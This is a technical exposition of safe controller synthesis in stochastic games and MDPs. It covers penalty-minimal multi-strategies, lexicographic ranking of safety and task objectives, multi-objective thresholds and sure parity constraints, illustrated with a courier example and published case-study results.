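Finding a single strategy that meets a limit is much easier than finding the most permissive multi-strategy. Dräger and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sound multi-strategy exists with a penalty at or below a given bound is NP-hard for static and dynamic penalties, with or without randomisation. They translate the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit, into a choice of actions to block. The weights become penalties and the values become rewards.

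For deterministic multi-strategies, the problem is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For randomised ones, the paper's best upper bound is PSPACE. Improving this bound would also improve the known bound for deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number, a long-standing open problem in computational geometry.

In practice, they hand the deterministic problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For a crash limit $\nu$, the program can take this form:

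$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s,a}\psi(s,a)\,(1-y_{s,a}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} c_{\text{start}} \le \nu,\\[2pt] \sum_a y_{s,a} \ge 1,\\[2pt] c_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,c_{s'} - (1-y_{s,a}).\end{cases}$$

The variable $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if action $a$ is open in state $s$ and 0 if it is blocked, and $\psi(s,a)$ is the penalty for blocking it. All the opponent's actions have $y_{s,a}=1$. $c_s$, between 0 and 1, is an upper bound on the crash probability from $s$, with $c_{\text{crash}}=1$. The second constraint keeps at least one action open in every state. The third makes $c_s$ at least as large as the risk of each open action, and has no effect for blocked actions because its right-hand side is then zero or less.

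In the courier game with every action open, $c$ must be at least 0.2 at the barrier and the gate, and therefore at least 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 at the start. Setting $y$ to 0 for "squeeze through" lowers the bound at the start to 0.1.

A requirement to reach a goal with *at least* some probability reverses the inequalities, and loops can then produce wrong values. If an agent can wait in place, the constraint for waiting becomes $x_s \le x_s$. Every number satisfies this, so the program could assign a high probability of success to an agent that waits forever. Dräger and colleagues prevent this by adding variables that force each state with a positive value to have a path towards an actual reward.

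Randomised multi-strategies don't fit into a linear program directly, because the constraints would multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values. The planner therefore restricts the probabilities to multiples of $1/M$ and simulates the random draw with additional chance states. Two sets of open actions per state are always enough, which keeps the enlarged game manageable. For example, with a crash limit of 0.1, the courier's ideal multi-strategy opens "short" with probability 0.357. If $M = 100$, the planner must use 0.35, which raises the penalty from 0.643 to 0.65.

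### Results on case studies

In the 2014 version of the work, Dräger and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of model, using an ordinary PC. The table gives results for deterministic multi-strategies:

| Model | Required property | States | Lowest penalty | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloud services | preferred machines used with probability ≥ 0.999 | 34,953 | 0.01 (dynamic) | 72.4 |
| stock-price app | expected response time within a limit | 23,137 | 0.0013 (static) | 17.3 |
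| energy-sharing protocol | user breaks the rules with probability ≤ 0.1 | 62,245 | 52 (static) | 51.0 |
| energy-sharing protocol | user breaks the rules with probability ≤ 0.01 | 62,245 | 186 (static) | 15.8 |
| futures investor | 90% of the highest expected profit | 21,593 | 1 (static) | 19.0 |
| team formation | task completed with probability ≥ 0.9999 | 96,666 | 0.704 (dynamic) | 2.3 |
| sensor network | agreement with probability ≥ 0.9999 | 1,240 | 2 (static) | 0.5 |

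Penalties can be compared only within the same model, because the designer chooses how much each action is worth. In the energy-sharing protocol, tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 more than tripled the penalty. The investor's result is easier to interpret. After buying shares immediately, the investor can act freely and still expect 90% of the best possible profit.

Solving time is hard to predict from the number of states. The largest model took 2.3 seconds, while the cloud model, about a third of its size, took 72 seconds. Each of the agent's actions adds a variable that must be 0 or 1, and handling these variables is the slowest part of the calculation. The solver produces a series of sound multi-strategies, each with a lower penalty than the last, so a user who runs out of time can stop it and keep the latest one.

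Randomisation brought small gains. In a 49-state version of the stock-price app, it reduced the penalty from 1.01 to 0.903 at $M = 300$. In the smaller team-formation model, with static penalties, the solver had reduced the penalty only from 264 to 263.94 when it reached its five-minute limit.

### When an action fails or a requirement changes

A controller that prescribes one action per state gives the agent no alternative when that action fails. A sound multi-strategy keeps its guarantee as long as every state the agent may reach still has an open action. For example, a courier with a crash limit of 0.1 may have two routes open. If the road is closed, the courier can take the short route and turn back at the barrier. The delivery may fail, but the crash risk stays within the limit.

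Ujma (2015), in *On Verification and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems at Runtime*, tested multi-strategies, which leave several actions open, on a real phone app that fetches stock prices. The app could use four data providers, with response times of 100, 200, 600 and 700 milliseconds. During a five-minute run, the provider in use failed every 30 seconds and stayed down for ten seconds. The app then picked a replacement at random if it had a single strategy, or switched to another provider that the multi-strategy allowed. Sixty updates took 111.13 seconds with the single strategy and 88.03 seconds with the multi-strategy.

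Part of this difference comes from the random replacement rule, and a plain list of providers ordered by speed might have done as well in this run. But such a list would not guarantee that the expected response time stays within its limit. Computing a new strategy after each failure keeps the guarantee, but Ujma found that this could take minutes for larger versions of the model, and the provider might be working again by then.

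Open actions also help when somebody adds a requirement. If two deterministic multi-strategies are sound for different properties, an agent that takes only actions open in both satisfies both properties. But some states may have no such action. For a crash limit of 0.1, the courier can keep both routes open but only "retreat" at the barrier. For a success probability of at least 0.6, it can keep both routes open but only "squeeze through" at the barrier. The two multi-strategies then share no action at the barrier, although the long route satisfies both requirements. The planner can fix this by treating the barrier as unsafe and pruning again, which removes "short" and leaves the long route.

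### Templates for requirements that never end

A memoryless, deterministic multi-strategy cannot express "wait as long as you like, but not forever". It must either leave waiting open, and risk that the agent never moves, or block it completely. Strategy templates can express such rules. Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, extended them from games without chance to stochastic games. A template contains three kinds of rule:

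- The agent must never take a prohibited action.
- The agent may take a co-live action only finitely many times.
- If the play keeps returning to states where actions from a live-group are available, the agent must keep taking some action from that group.

For the waiting agent, the template needs only a live-group containing "go". The agent can wait any finite number of times, but every strategy that follows the template eventually chooses "go".

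Phalakarn and colleagues give algorithms that compute templates for safety, reachability, parity and other conditions. Every strategy that follows a template satisfies its condition with probability one wherever that is possible. If an action becomes unavailable, the planner can add it to the template's prohibited actions and look for a strategy that follows the changed template. If it was the only action in a live-group, the agent must eventually stop returning to the state where the action was available, and the planner may have to solve the game again.

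These rules concern what happens in the long run, so they suit requirements that must hold with probability one. They cannot enforce a probability limit such as 0.75, which depends on how often the agent takes each risk. Baier and colleagues therefore require the agent to stay in a chosen region with probability at least $\lambda$ and, as long as it stays there, to satisfy the parity condition with probability one. Together, these two requirements guarantee that the parity condition holds with probability at least $\lambda$.

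In one example, a robot starts at one of two locations with equal probability and has to reach a factory. From either location, it can take a safe path or a risky one, and on the risky path it gets stuck forever with probability 0.5. Once at the factory, it must service the machines again and again but may enter a radiation area only finitely often. A template can handle both of these factory requirements.

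The journey needs a certificate for the probability $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.75$, the robot may get stuck with probability at most 0.25. As in the two-room example, the planner can divide this risk in different ways, such as 0.5 at the first location and none at the second, or 0.25 at each. The certificate records the division, so the robot can check each choice locally.

Baier and colleagues call the combination of certificate and template an actionable strategy certificate. In general, they find it with a heuristic and don't try to capture every acceptable strategy. But when the goal is to achieve the highest possible probability from every state, they prove that the certificate always allows at least one strategy and that every strategy it allows is optimal. They also built a prototype and used it to adapt a strategy at run time, whereas Phalakarn and colleagues did not implement their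 algorithms.

### How many disturbances break a strategy

An agent may fail to carry out an action even when that action is open. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) consider a drone that is steered upward but pushed to the right by the wind. Modelling the wind as ordinary chance can hide how close the drone is to failure, while assuming it blows whenever it does the most harm may rule out every efficient route. They instead measure a strategy's breaking point, which is the number of such disturbances an adversary needs to make the strategy violate its requirement.

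In a stochastic game, the count can be the average over all plays or the worst case, meaning the largest number of disturbances on any play that can occur, and the two can differ considerably. Suppose the courier's crash limit is 0.1 and a disturbance makes the courier take the other available action. A courier that plans to take the long route, and to retreat if it reaches the barrier, has a worst-case breaking point of 2. One disturbance sends it down the short route, where the crash probability is exactly 0.1, and a second disturbance at the barrier pushes the probability over the limit.

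The average is lower because the adversary doesn't have to interfere on every trip. It is enough to disturb the courier at the start on slightly more than 36% of trips, and again whenever the courier reaches the barrier, which takes about 0.68 disturbances per trip.

A courier who plans to take the short route and retreat also meets the limit of 0.1, but with no margin. A disturbance at the barrier breaks the limit even if it happens on only a tiny fraction of trips, so the adversary can keep the average number of disturbances per trip as close to zero as it likes. The multi-strategy that blocks only "squeeze through" allows both plans, but the breaking point is a reason to prefer the long route.

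Grover and colleagues can compute the average breaking point of a given memoryless, deterministic strategy for an MDP in polynomial time. Their method for computing the worst-case breaking point needs polynomial space. To find the strategy with the highest average breaking point, they solve a stochastic game in which the adversary tries to break the strategy with as few disturbances as possible. Some strategies for reaching a goal can withstand any finite number of disturbances, such as when wind only delays a drone. For these, they measure how frequent the disturbances must be to stop the agent from reaching its goal with the required probability.

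## Ranking safety above the task when no strategy is fully safe

If the long road closes, the courier has only the short route, which can end in a crash. The start is then outside the safe region, so no strategy satisfies the hard constraint and the planning problem has no solution.

A designer could replace the ban on crashing with a limit on the probability of a crash, but any limit below 0.1 is also impossible to meet. Pruning doesn't help the designer choose the limit, because it groups the start, where the courier can keep that probability down to 0.1, with the ledge, where a crash is certain.

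A lexicographic order ranks safety above the task without a numerical trade-off between them. The agent first maximizes the probability of safety, then uses the task objective to choose among the strategies that achieve this maximum.

### The lexicographic value

Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, brought this idea to stochastic games. A pair $(x_1,x_2)$ ranks below $(y_1,y_2)$ if $x_1 < y_1$, or if $x_1 = y_1$ and $x_2 < y_2$. With safety first, the lexicographic value is

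$$\sup_{\sigma}\;\inf_{\tau}\;\big(\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{never crash}),\;\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{reach } T)\big),$$

where the supremum and infimum both use this order. The definition extends to any number of objectives, each of which asks the agent either to reach or to avoid certain states.

Without the long route, the courier's only decision is what to do at the barrier. The two possible rankings lead to opposite choices:

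| Ranking | Choice at the barrier | Highest crash probability | Guaranteed probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety first | retreat | 0.10 | 0 |
| task first | squeeze through | 0.28 | 0.72 |

With the long route open, putting safety first gives a crash probability of 0 and a delivery probability of 0.6, as pruning does. This ranking gives the same result as the hard constraint whenever a safe strategy exists, and it still produces a strategy when none is fully safe.

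### One objective at a time

The algorithm handles the objectives in order of importance.

1. Solve the game for the first objective alone.
2. Delete every action, of either player, that is not optimal for that objective.
3. Solve the next objective in the remaining game, and continue in the same way.

With safety ranked first, the courier can stay safe with probability 1 from the barrier and the gate, 0.9 from the start and 0 from the ledge. Step 2 deletes "squeeze through". The opponent keeps both actions at the gate because neither lowers the courier's safety. In the remaining game, the opponent blocks, the courier retreats, and the guaranteed probability of delivery is 0.

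Ranking the task above safety needs more care, because a strategy that uses only optimal actions may not itself be optimal. Suppose the courier may also wait at the start for as long as it likes. Waiting once doesn't reduce its chance of delivering, since it can still deliver with probability 0.72 afterwards, so step 2 keeps "wait". But when the algorithm then maximizes safety, the safest strategy in the remaining game is to wait forever. The courier then never crashes but also never delivers, even though delivery is the more important objective.

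Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by requiring the agent to exhaust its chances of reaching the more important target. They define a final set $F$, which in this case contains the target and every state from which the agent can no longer guarantee any chance of reaching it. They then replace the safety objective with a weighted reachability objective,

$$\sum_{t \in F} \Pr(\text{the play enters } F \text{ at } t)\; w(t),$$

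where $w(t)$ is the highest probability of safety that the agent can guarantee from $t$. For the courier, $F$ consists of goal, home, ledge and crash, with weights 1, 1, 0 and 0. Waiting forever never enters $F$ and so scores 0, while going short and squeezing through scores 0.72.

Putting safety first avoids this problem, because every strategy that uses only safety-optimal actions achieves the maximum safety. Waiting forever is then an acceptable strategy. If the courier could wait at the start, putting safety first would keep it there, where it would never crash or make a delivery.

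### Memory and computing time

In the courier game, the play ends when the courier reaches the goal or crashes. In other games, the play continues after the agent reaches one of its targets, and the agent may have to remember which objectives are already settled.

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with two targets. The opponent controls the more important one and can keep the play there forever. The agent should therefore visit the less important target first, return to the starting state, and then go to the more important one. It needs memory because it takes a different action on each of its two visits to the starting state.

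The algorithm solves such games recursively. When play reaches a state that settles an objective, the algorithm removes that objective and solves the smaller problem from there. It then uses the resulting values as weights in the larger problem. With $n$ objectives, there are at most $2^n-1$ problems to solve. The agent never needs to randomise, and one bit of memory per objective is enough.

If the play ends whenever it settles an objective, the algorithm needs $n+m$ runs of an ordinary solver, where $m$ is the number of safety objectives. The courier game needs three runs. The formula comes from *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work.

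For a fixed number of objectives, deciding whether the agent can achieve a given lexicographic value is in both NP and coNP, so a computer can check a certificate for either answer in polynomial time. The best bound Chatterjee and colleagues cite for a single objective is the same, so ranking a few objectives adds little difficulty in theory. When the number of objectives can grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and the known algorithms may need exponential time even if they always guess correctly.

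Lexicographic games are also determined, so it doesn't matter which player commits to a strategy first.

### What the second number guarantees

Step 2 deletes the opponent's suboptimal actions as well as the agent's, which changes the meaning of the second number. Suppose the opponent at the gate has two different actions. "Lure" leads to the goal or a crash with equal probability, and "lock" sends the courier home. When safety ranks first, the algorithm assumes that the opponent lures, because luring does more harm to safety. It deletes "lock" and returns a lexicographic value of (0.45, 0.45) at the start.

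The courier stays safe with probability at least 0.45 against every opponent. But an opponent that only wants to stop deliveries will lock the gate, which reduces the probability of delivery to 0. The 0.45 probability of delivery holds only against an opponent that harms safety as much as it can. A designer who needs a guarantee for the task against every opponent has to solve a different problem.

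This can't happen when the agent can guarantee safety with probability 1. In that case, no opponent action in the safe region can reduce safety, so the algorithm keeps all of those actions, and the second number is the usual worst-case guarantee. The numbers in the courier game without the long route are also guarantees, because always blocking is the opponent's most damaging strategy for both objectives.

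### Experiments and ties

Chatterjee and colleagues added the algorithm to PRISM-games, a program for analysing stochastic games, and tested it on four kinds of game. The table shows the largest version of each:

| Game | Objectives in order | States | Actions per state, before and after the first objective | Seconds, ranked | Seconds, each objective separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dice | win; draw | 96,295 | 1.48; 1.48 | 3 | 2 |
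| self-driving car | avoid an accident; arrive | 502 | 1.56; 1.07 | under 1 | under 1 |
| rescue robot | save a person; avoid damage to itself | 400,000 | 2.52; 1.01 | 548 | 435 |
| intruder | avoid an observer; escape; find treasure | 1,436,404 | 2.13; 1.51 | 281 | 172 |

Ranking the objectives took 26% longer than solving them separately for the rescue robot and 63% longer for the intruder. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the extra time is greater when more actions remain after each step, because the later objectives then require more computation.

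A lower-ranked objective may affect few decisions. When the rescue robot is limited to the actions that are best for the person, at most about 1% of states still offer a choice, so its second objective, avoiding damage, can affect decisions only in those states. For the car, arriving at its destination can affect decisions in at most about 7% of states.

A ranking also depends on exact ties. If two routes have the same crash risk of 0.1 but measurements put one at 0.1001, the ranking discards that route, even if it delivers far more parcels. Rounding in the solver can have the same effect. PRISM-games computes approximate values and stops when they change by no more than $10^{-8}$ per round, so the experiments measured running time rather than exact lexicographic values. A hard constraint that the agent can satisfy avoids this problem, because pruning depends only on which outcomes are possible.

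### Should safety always rank first?

Against an opponent that always blocks, putting safety first leads to an average of 10 crashes and no deliveries per hundred trips, while putting the task first leads to 28 crashes and 72 deliveries. Against this opponent, the safety-first policy exposes the courier to the ledge without any deliveries, so it makes sense only if the courier has to set out anyway or the gate is often open.

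Compared with retreating, squeezing through raises the probability of a crash by 18 percentage points and the probability of delivery by 72. If a delivery earns 1 point and a crash loses $c$ points, the courier should squeeze through when $c$ is below 4. A courier that ranks safety first retreats however small $c$ is.

The ranking also doesn't depend on how much risk a strategy adds. If squeezing through failed only once in a million attempts, it would raise the crash probability from 0.1 to 0.1000009 and the guaranteed probability of delivery from 0 to almost 0.9. Under safety first, the courier would still retreat. It's hard to defend this choice when the courier has already accepted a risk of 0.1 by setting out.

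Ranking the task first has the same defect in reverse. Suppose a tunnel at the barrier led to the goal with probability 0.79 and home otherwise. The courier would still squeeze through the barrier rather than take the tunnel, adding a 0.2 risk of a crash there to raise its chance of success by one percentage point.

For the rescue robot, the task should probably come first. Chatterjee and colleagues rank it above safety because the task is to save a person, while the safety objective protects only the robot. For the car, they rank avoiding accidents first, because an accident may injure people. The ranking has to reflect how bad each failure would be, whichever objective is called "safety".

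The extended version includes experiments in which the order changes the result. These use MDPs and tasks that may continue forever. In one, a robot on a 4 × 7 grid has to keep visiting one of two pairs of outposts, avoid dangerous zones, and recharge at least once. Chatterjee and colleagues obtained these probabilities:

| First objective | Keeps visiting outposts | Avoids danger | Recharges |
|---|---|---|---|
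| visiting outposts | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| avoiding danger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Putting safety first removes a 25% risk of entering a dangerous zone but halves the probability of completing the main task. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens in the zone.

In another example, a household robot starts upstairs. It can try to clean the stairs, but it falls with probability 0.5 and can then clean only the ground floor. If cleaning the upper floor repeatedly has the highest priority, the robot achieves this with probability 1 but never cleans the stairs or the ground floor. If cleaning the stairs has the highest priority, it achieves each of the three objectives with probability 0.5.

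For MDPs, the 2023 algorithm solves problems with such rankings in polynomial time when the objectives depend only on which states are visited infinitely often. It finds the regions where the agent can stay forever. Within a region, each combination of these objectives is achievable either with probability 1 or not at all, so the remaining problem is to reach the best regions. In a game, the opponent may prevent the agent from staying in a region, and Chatterjee and colleagues left the problem open for games.

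### Setting several thresholds instead

The lowest achievable risk is useful even to a designer who rejects a strict ranking, because no lower crash limit can be guaranteed. For the courier without a safe route, that minimum is 0.1. If the courier squeezes through with probability $q$, it crashes with probability at most $0.1+0.18q$ and delivers with probability at least $0.72q$. A crash limit of 0.12 therefore allows a guaranteed delivery probability of 0.08, and a limit of 0.19 allows 0.36.

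Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, study requirements of this kind, such as "deliver with probability at least 0.36 and stay safe with probability at least 0.81". For games that are certain to end, they approximate the set of all combinations the agent can guarantee by working backwards:

- At an agent state, take the combinations available after each action and all mixtures of them.
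- At an opponent state, keep only the combinations available after every action.
- At a chance state, take the probability-weighted average of the sets that follow.

Each pair here gives the probability of delivery first and the probability of safety second. At the barrier, the courier's best combinations form the line from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.8), and the opponent can limit the courier to this line by blocking the gate. Averaging this line with the certain crash at the ledge gives the line from (0, 0.9) to (0.72, 0.72) at the start. Each ranking's best point is one end of this line, and the courier can reach either end without randomising. To reach a point in between, such as (0.36, 0.81), it has to toss a coin at the barrier.

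The courier game needs only a few rounds of this calculation because it has no loops. But the general bound on the number of rounds exceeds 20 billion for a game with eight states, two probabilities to guarantee, a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01.

### Why thresholds are harder than rankings

One bit of memory per objective is enough for an agent that ranks its objectives, but an agent that must meet a probability threshold for each of several objectives can need infinite memory, even in a game that is certain to end. Chen and colleagues prove that infinite memory can be necessary, using a game in which the agent must reach each of three end states with probability 1/3.

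The play follows a loop. At two points on each lap, the play may leave the loop at random, and if it does, the agent chooses the probability of reaching each end state. After each of these points, the opponent can stop the loop with a "check", which sends exactly one third of the remaining probability to a particular end state. The agent must therefore have given that end state exactly one third of the probability that has already left the loop.

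Correcting the total for one end state disturbs the total for another, and the next correction has to be larger. At the first point, the agent must choose the first end state directly with probability 1/3 on the first lap, then 2/3, 5/6, 11/12 and so on. These probabilities never repeat, so a strategy with finite memory cannot produce them all.

Chen and colleagues use the same mechanism to show that no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable deterministic strategy exists. They encode a two-counter machine, a simple device that can compute anything a computer can. The agent represents a counter value of $c$ by a probability of $2/(3\cdot 2^c)$, so adding one to the counter means halving the probability. A deterministic agent can produce these probabilities by choosing how long to stay in a loop with chance moves. The opponent's checks ensure that the agent updates the counters correctly.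 The agent has a winning strategy exactly when the machine never stops, which no algorithm can decide in general.

The proof doesn't cover agents that may randomise, and the question remains open for them. Chen and colleagues do show that problems combining thresholds with "and" and "or" are PSPACE-hard for such agents.

Requiring a strategy to meet only one of several thresholds is easier. When the thresholds concern expected total rewards, the problem is NP-complete, and a memoryless deterministic strategy is enough. But a strategy that meets this requirement may not guarantee any particular threshold. In an example from *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives*, the opponent alone chooses between two targets. The agent cannot guarantee any chance of reaching a particular one, but whatever the opponent does, at least one is reached with probability 0.5 or more. If the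 alternatives were "stay safe" and "finish the task", the opponent could decide which one the agent achieved.

Thresholds can still be practical in games that are certain to end. In *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2013) build strategies for autonomous urban driving from the combinations of thresholds the agent can guarantee. Their strategies update memory at random because deterministic strategies may need infinite memory.

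### Progress on the all-or-nothing cases

In 2026, Graf and colleagues made progress on requirements that must hold either with probability one or with positive probability. They showed that if the agent must meet every requirement on a list, and each requirement is to reach or avoid certain states, the game is determined and deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete.

The proof is simple for objectives that need only a positive probability. If the agent has a strategy for each of $k$ such objectives, it can choose one of these strategies uniformly at random before the first move, and each objective keeps at least $1/k$ of the probability it had under its own strategy. This random choice does not work when the objectives must hold with probability one, so the agent has to reach a first target from which it can still achieve all the others.

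When both kinds of requirement are combined with "and" and "or", the game may no longer be determined, and deciding whether the agent can win becomes NEXPTIME-hard, so some cases need exponential time.

When the courier has no safe route, this approach can show that the courier can't guarantee safety with probability one but can give both safety and delivery a positive probability. It doesn't distinguish a crash risk of 0.1 from one of 0.28, so choosing between retreating and squeezing through still requires a ranking, a threshold or a penalty.

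## Retrying until success: a hard constraint that pruning cannot enforce

A crash happens at a definite moment, and pruning deletes the actions that could lead to it. Some hard constraints are not violated at any particular moment. Suppose a courier may try a jammed door any number of times but must not keep trying forever. The courier can still give up after any finite number of failures, so only an endless series of attempts breaks the rule.

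### Constraints on the long run

A Büchi condition requires a play to visit a given set of states infinitely often, as in "recharge again and again". A co-Büchi condition requires it to visit the set only finitely often, as in "eventually stop trying". Both are parity conditions with two numbers, where the largest recurring number must be even. Giving states in the set number 2 and all others number 1 means the play must keep returning to the set. Giving states in the set number 1 and all others number 0 means it must eventually stop visiting the set.

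A Streett condition is a list of pairs $(E_i,F_i)$ of sets of states. For each pair, a play that visits $E_i$ infinitely often must also visit $F_i$ infinitely often. For example, one pair can express the requirement that a system keep answering requests if they keep arriving. A pair with an empty $F_i$ is a co-Büchi condition.

Changing any finite beginning of a play does not affect whether the play satisfies these conditions. An agent can therefore work on its task for any finite time and then switch to a fallback, as long as it is still in a state where a fallback exists. To find those states, the planner treats chance as a second opponent and solves an ordinary two-player game. It then prunes every action that could lead out of this set of states. This pruning is still necessary, but it no longer guarantees that every remaining strategy satisfies the hard constraint.

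### The retry game

Yamauchi and Tei show what goes wrong with a very small game. In a version for the courier, it has three states:

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| door | try | goal (0.5) or door (0.5) |
| door | stop | home |
| goal, home | none | the play stays there for ever |

The hard constraint is to be at the door only finitely often, and the task is to reach the goal. A courier who tries up to $N$ times and then stops succeeds with probability $1-2^{-N}$, which is 0.5 for one try, 0.97 for five and 0.999 for ten. This probability approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the value of the game is 1.

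No strategy attains that value. If the courier never stopped, one possible play would consist entirely of failures. That play would have probability zero, but a sure constraint still covers it. Every sure strategy must therefore stop after some number $N$ of failures, and the courier then goes home with probability $2^{-N}$. Randomising doesn't help, because a courier who stops with probability 0.01 after each failure could still never stop, so the strategy isn't sure.

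Chatterjee and Piterman had already used almost the same game to separate almost-sure from limit-sure success. An agent wins limit-surely if, for every probability below 1, it has a strategy that succeeds with at least that probability. In a stochastic game with one parity condition, an agent that can win limit-surely can also win almost surely. This can fail, even in an MDP, when a second parity condition must hold surely.

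### Why deleting actions does not work

The courier can stop at any time, so every state of the retry game has a fallback and pruning deletes nothing. Deleting actions by hand doesn't help either, just as a fixed list of open actions could not express "wait as long as you like, but not forever". The courier may try forever if both actions stay, can't succeed if "try" is deleted, and can't give up if "stop" is deleted.

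A table of permitted actions that depends on the whole history has the same problem. To allow every sure strategy, it must permit another try after any number of failures, so it also permits the courier to try forever. The table can exclude a play only by forbidding an action at some finite point, and at every finite point of the all-failure play the courier could still stop in time.

A planner can add a counter to the game and delete "try" after $N$ failures. This turns the constraint into a safety condition, much as Wen and colleagues replaced "again and again" with deadlines. Every remaining strategy is sure, but the limit also rules out sure strategies that try more than $N$ times. A higher limit is always slightly better, though in the retry game a limit of 20 lowers the success probability by less than one millionth.

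The strategy templates of Phalakarn and colleagues can express the rule without a limit, but the agent still has to decide when to stop.

### What an almost-sure constraint permits

If the constraint only has to hold with probability 1, the courier can keep trying until the door opens, like the sender that resends a lost message until it arrives. The courier can then succeed with probability 1, whereas under the sure constraint it can succeed only with probabilities below 1. This gap cannot arise for the constraint "never crash".

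The difference is one play of probability zero, but it matters if the model is wrong. If the door is permanently locked, a courier with the almost-sure strategy retries forever, while one with a sure strategy gives up after $N$ tries.

Penalties cannot enforce the sure constraint. Suppose the courier loses a million points for trying forever. If the courier keeps trying until the door opens, the probability of trying forever is zero, so the expected penalty is zero and the strategy remains optimal. Yamauchi and Tei note that this is true of any bounded penalty.

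### When every fixed limit ruins the task

A limit on the number of tries makes almost no difference to the courier, but in other problems any fixed limit makes the task impossible. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) gives an MDP that is like a robot with two chargers. The free charger works half the time, and the backup always works. The robot must be certain to recharge infinitely often, and its task is to use the backup only finitely often.

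A robot with finite memory succeeds at this task with probability 0, because with probability 1 it uses the backup infinitely often. It has to allow for the play on which the free charger never works, and it can count failures only up to some limit $n$, so it must turn to the backup after at most $n$ failures in a row. A run of $n$ failures has probability $2^{-n}$, so with probability 1 such runs keep occurring.

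A robot that becomes more patient over time succeeds with probability 1. In round $i$, it tries the free charger up to $i$ times and uses the backup only if every try fails. Each round ends with a charge, so the robot surely recharges again and again. Round $i$ needs the backup with probability $2^{-i}$, and

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots = 1,$$

so the robot uses the backup once on average in its entire, infinite life. With probability one, it uses the backup only finitely often.

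Berthon and colleagues also describe a case in which the agent can use its backup only once, because doing so ends the task. If the robot allows ten tries in the first round before using the backup, and one more try each round after that, the probability that it ever needs the backup is at most $2^{-10}+2^{-11}+\dots = 1/512$. Allowing more tries at the start brings the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1, but it never reaches 1. With finite memory, the probability of success is again 0.

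These zeros depend on the task lasting forever. A robot that switches to the backup after 40 failures in a row has finite memory and uses the backup about once in 1.1 trillion rounds. Over any period that matters to its owner, it does practically as well as the robot with infinite memory.

The same gap can appear in an average cost. Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016), in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, study controllers that must satisfy a logical specification on every execution while using as little power, or as few sensors, as possible on average. In their example, the agent's starting state has a cost of 1 per step, but the agent must visit another state again and again. One action reaches that state with probability 1/2. Another is certain to satisfy the constraint but incurs a cost of 10 per step from then on.

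Every finite-memory strategy that satisfies the constraint eventually takes the costly action, so its average cost is 10. Strategies with infinite memory can bring the expected average cost as close to 1 as desired, though none achieves exactly 1. If the constraint only has to hold almost surely, finite memory is enough to approach the lowest cost, and a planner can compute that cost in polynomial time.

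Almagor and colleagues explain why an agent cannot simply alternate between its two goals. If the hard constraint were a limit on average spending, an agent that had overspent could spend less until the average recovered, return to its task, and repeat this forever. This doesn't work for a parity condition, because the lapses may recur forever and violate it.

### Reaching a target in an MDP

Finite memory is enough in an MDP if the task is only to reach a target. To decide whether an agent can surely satisfy a parity condition and reach the target with probability at least $c$, Berthon and colleagues use the following method:

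1. Prune every state from which the agent cannot surely satisfy the parity condition.
2. Compute the highest probability $v^*$ of reaching the target in the remaining MDP, ignoring the condition.
3. If $c < v^*$, answer yes. The agent can pursue the target until its probability of having reached it exceeds $c$, and then switch to a fallback.
4. If $c > v^*$, answer no.
5. If $c = v^*$, delete every action that lowers the best chance of reaching the target, and every state from which the target is out of reach. Rescale the remaining probabilities and check whether the agent can reach the target almost surely while surely satisfying the condition.

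The deletions in step 5 apply only until the agent reaches the target. In the retry game, $v^*=1$. For $c=0.99$, step 3 returns yes. For $c=1$, step 5 deletes "stop", which leaves the courier without a sure strategy, so the answer is no.

After pruning, the long-run constraint does not lower the value of a reachability task, although it may prevent the agent from attaining that value. The decision problem is in both NP and coNP. It is at least as hard as solving a parity game, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

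With several targets, the agent may be able to attain some of the best combinations of probabilities but not others. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, illustrate this with a game show where a contestant can win a bike, a surfboard or both. The contestant chooses a pair of dice and then rolls either die of that pair:

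| Pair | Red die | Green die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | roll again (3 faces), both prizes (1), bike (2) | surfboard (6) |
| 2 | roll again (3 faces), both prizes (1), surfboard (2) | both prizes (2), bike (2), surfboard (2) |

The contestant may roll the red die any finite number of times. Without this rule, always rolling the red die of pair 1 would win the bike with probability 1 and the surfboard with probability 1/3. With pair 2, these probabilities would be 1/3 and 1, respectively. The best combinations lie on the line between these two points, where the probabilities add up to 4/3.

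Under the rule, the contestant must switch to the green die after some number of failures. With pair 2, the green die gives each prize with probability 2/3, so its total is also 4/3. The contestant can therefore randomise to attain every point on the line from (2/3, 2/3) up to, but not including, (1/3, 1). The green die of pair 1 gives only the surfboard, a total of 1, so no sure strategy attains a point on the line with a bike probability above 2/3.

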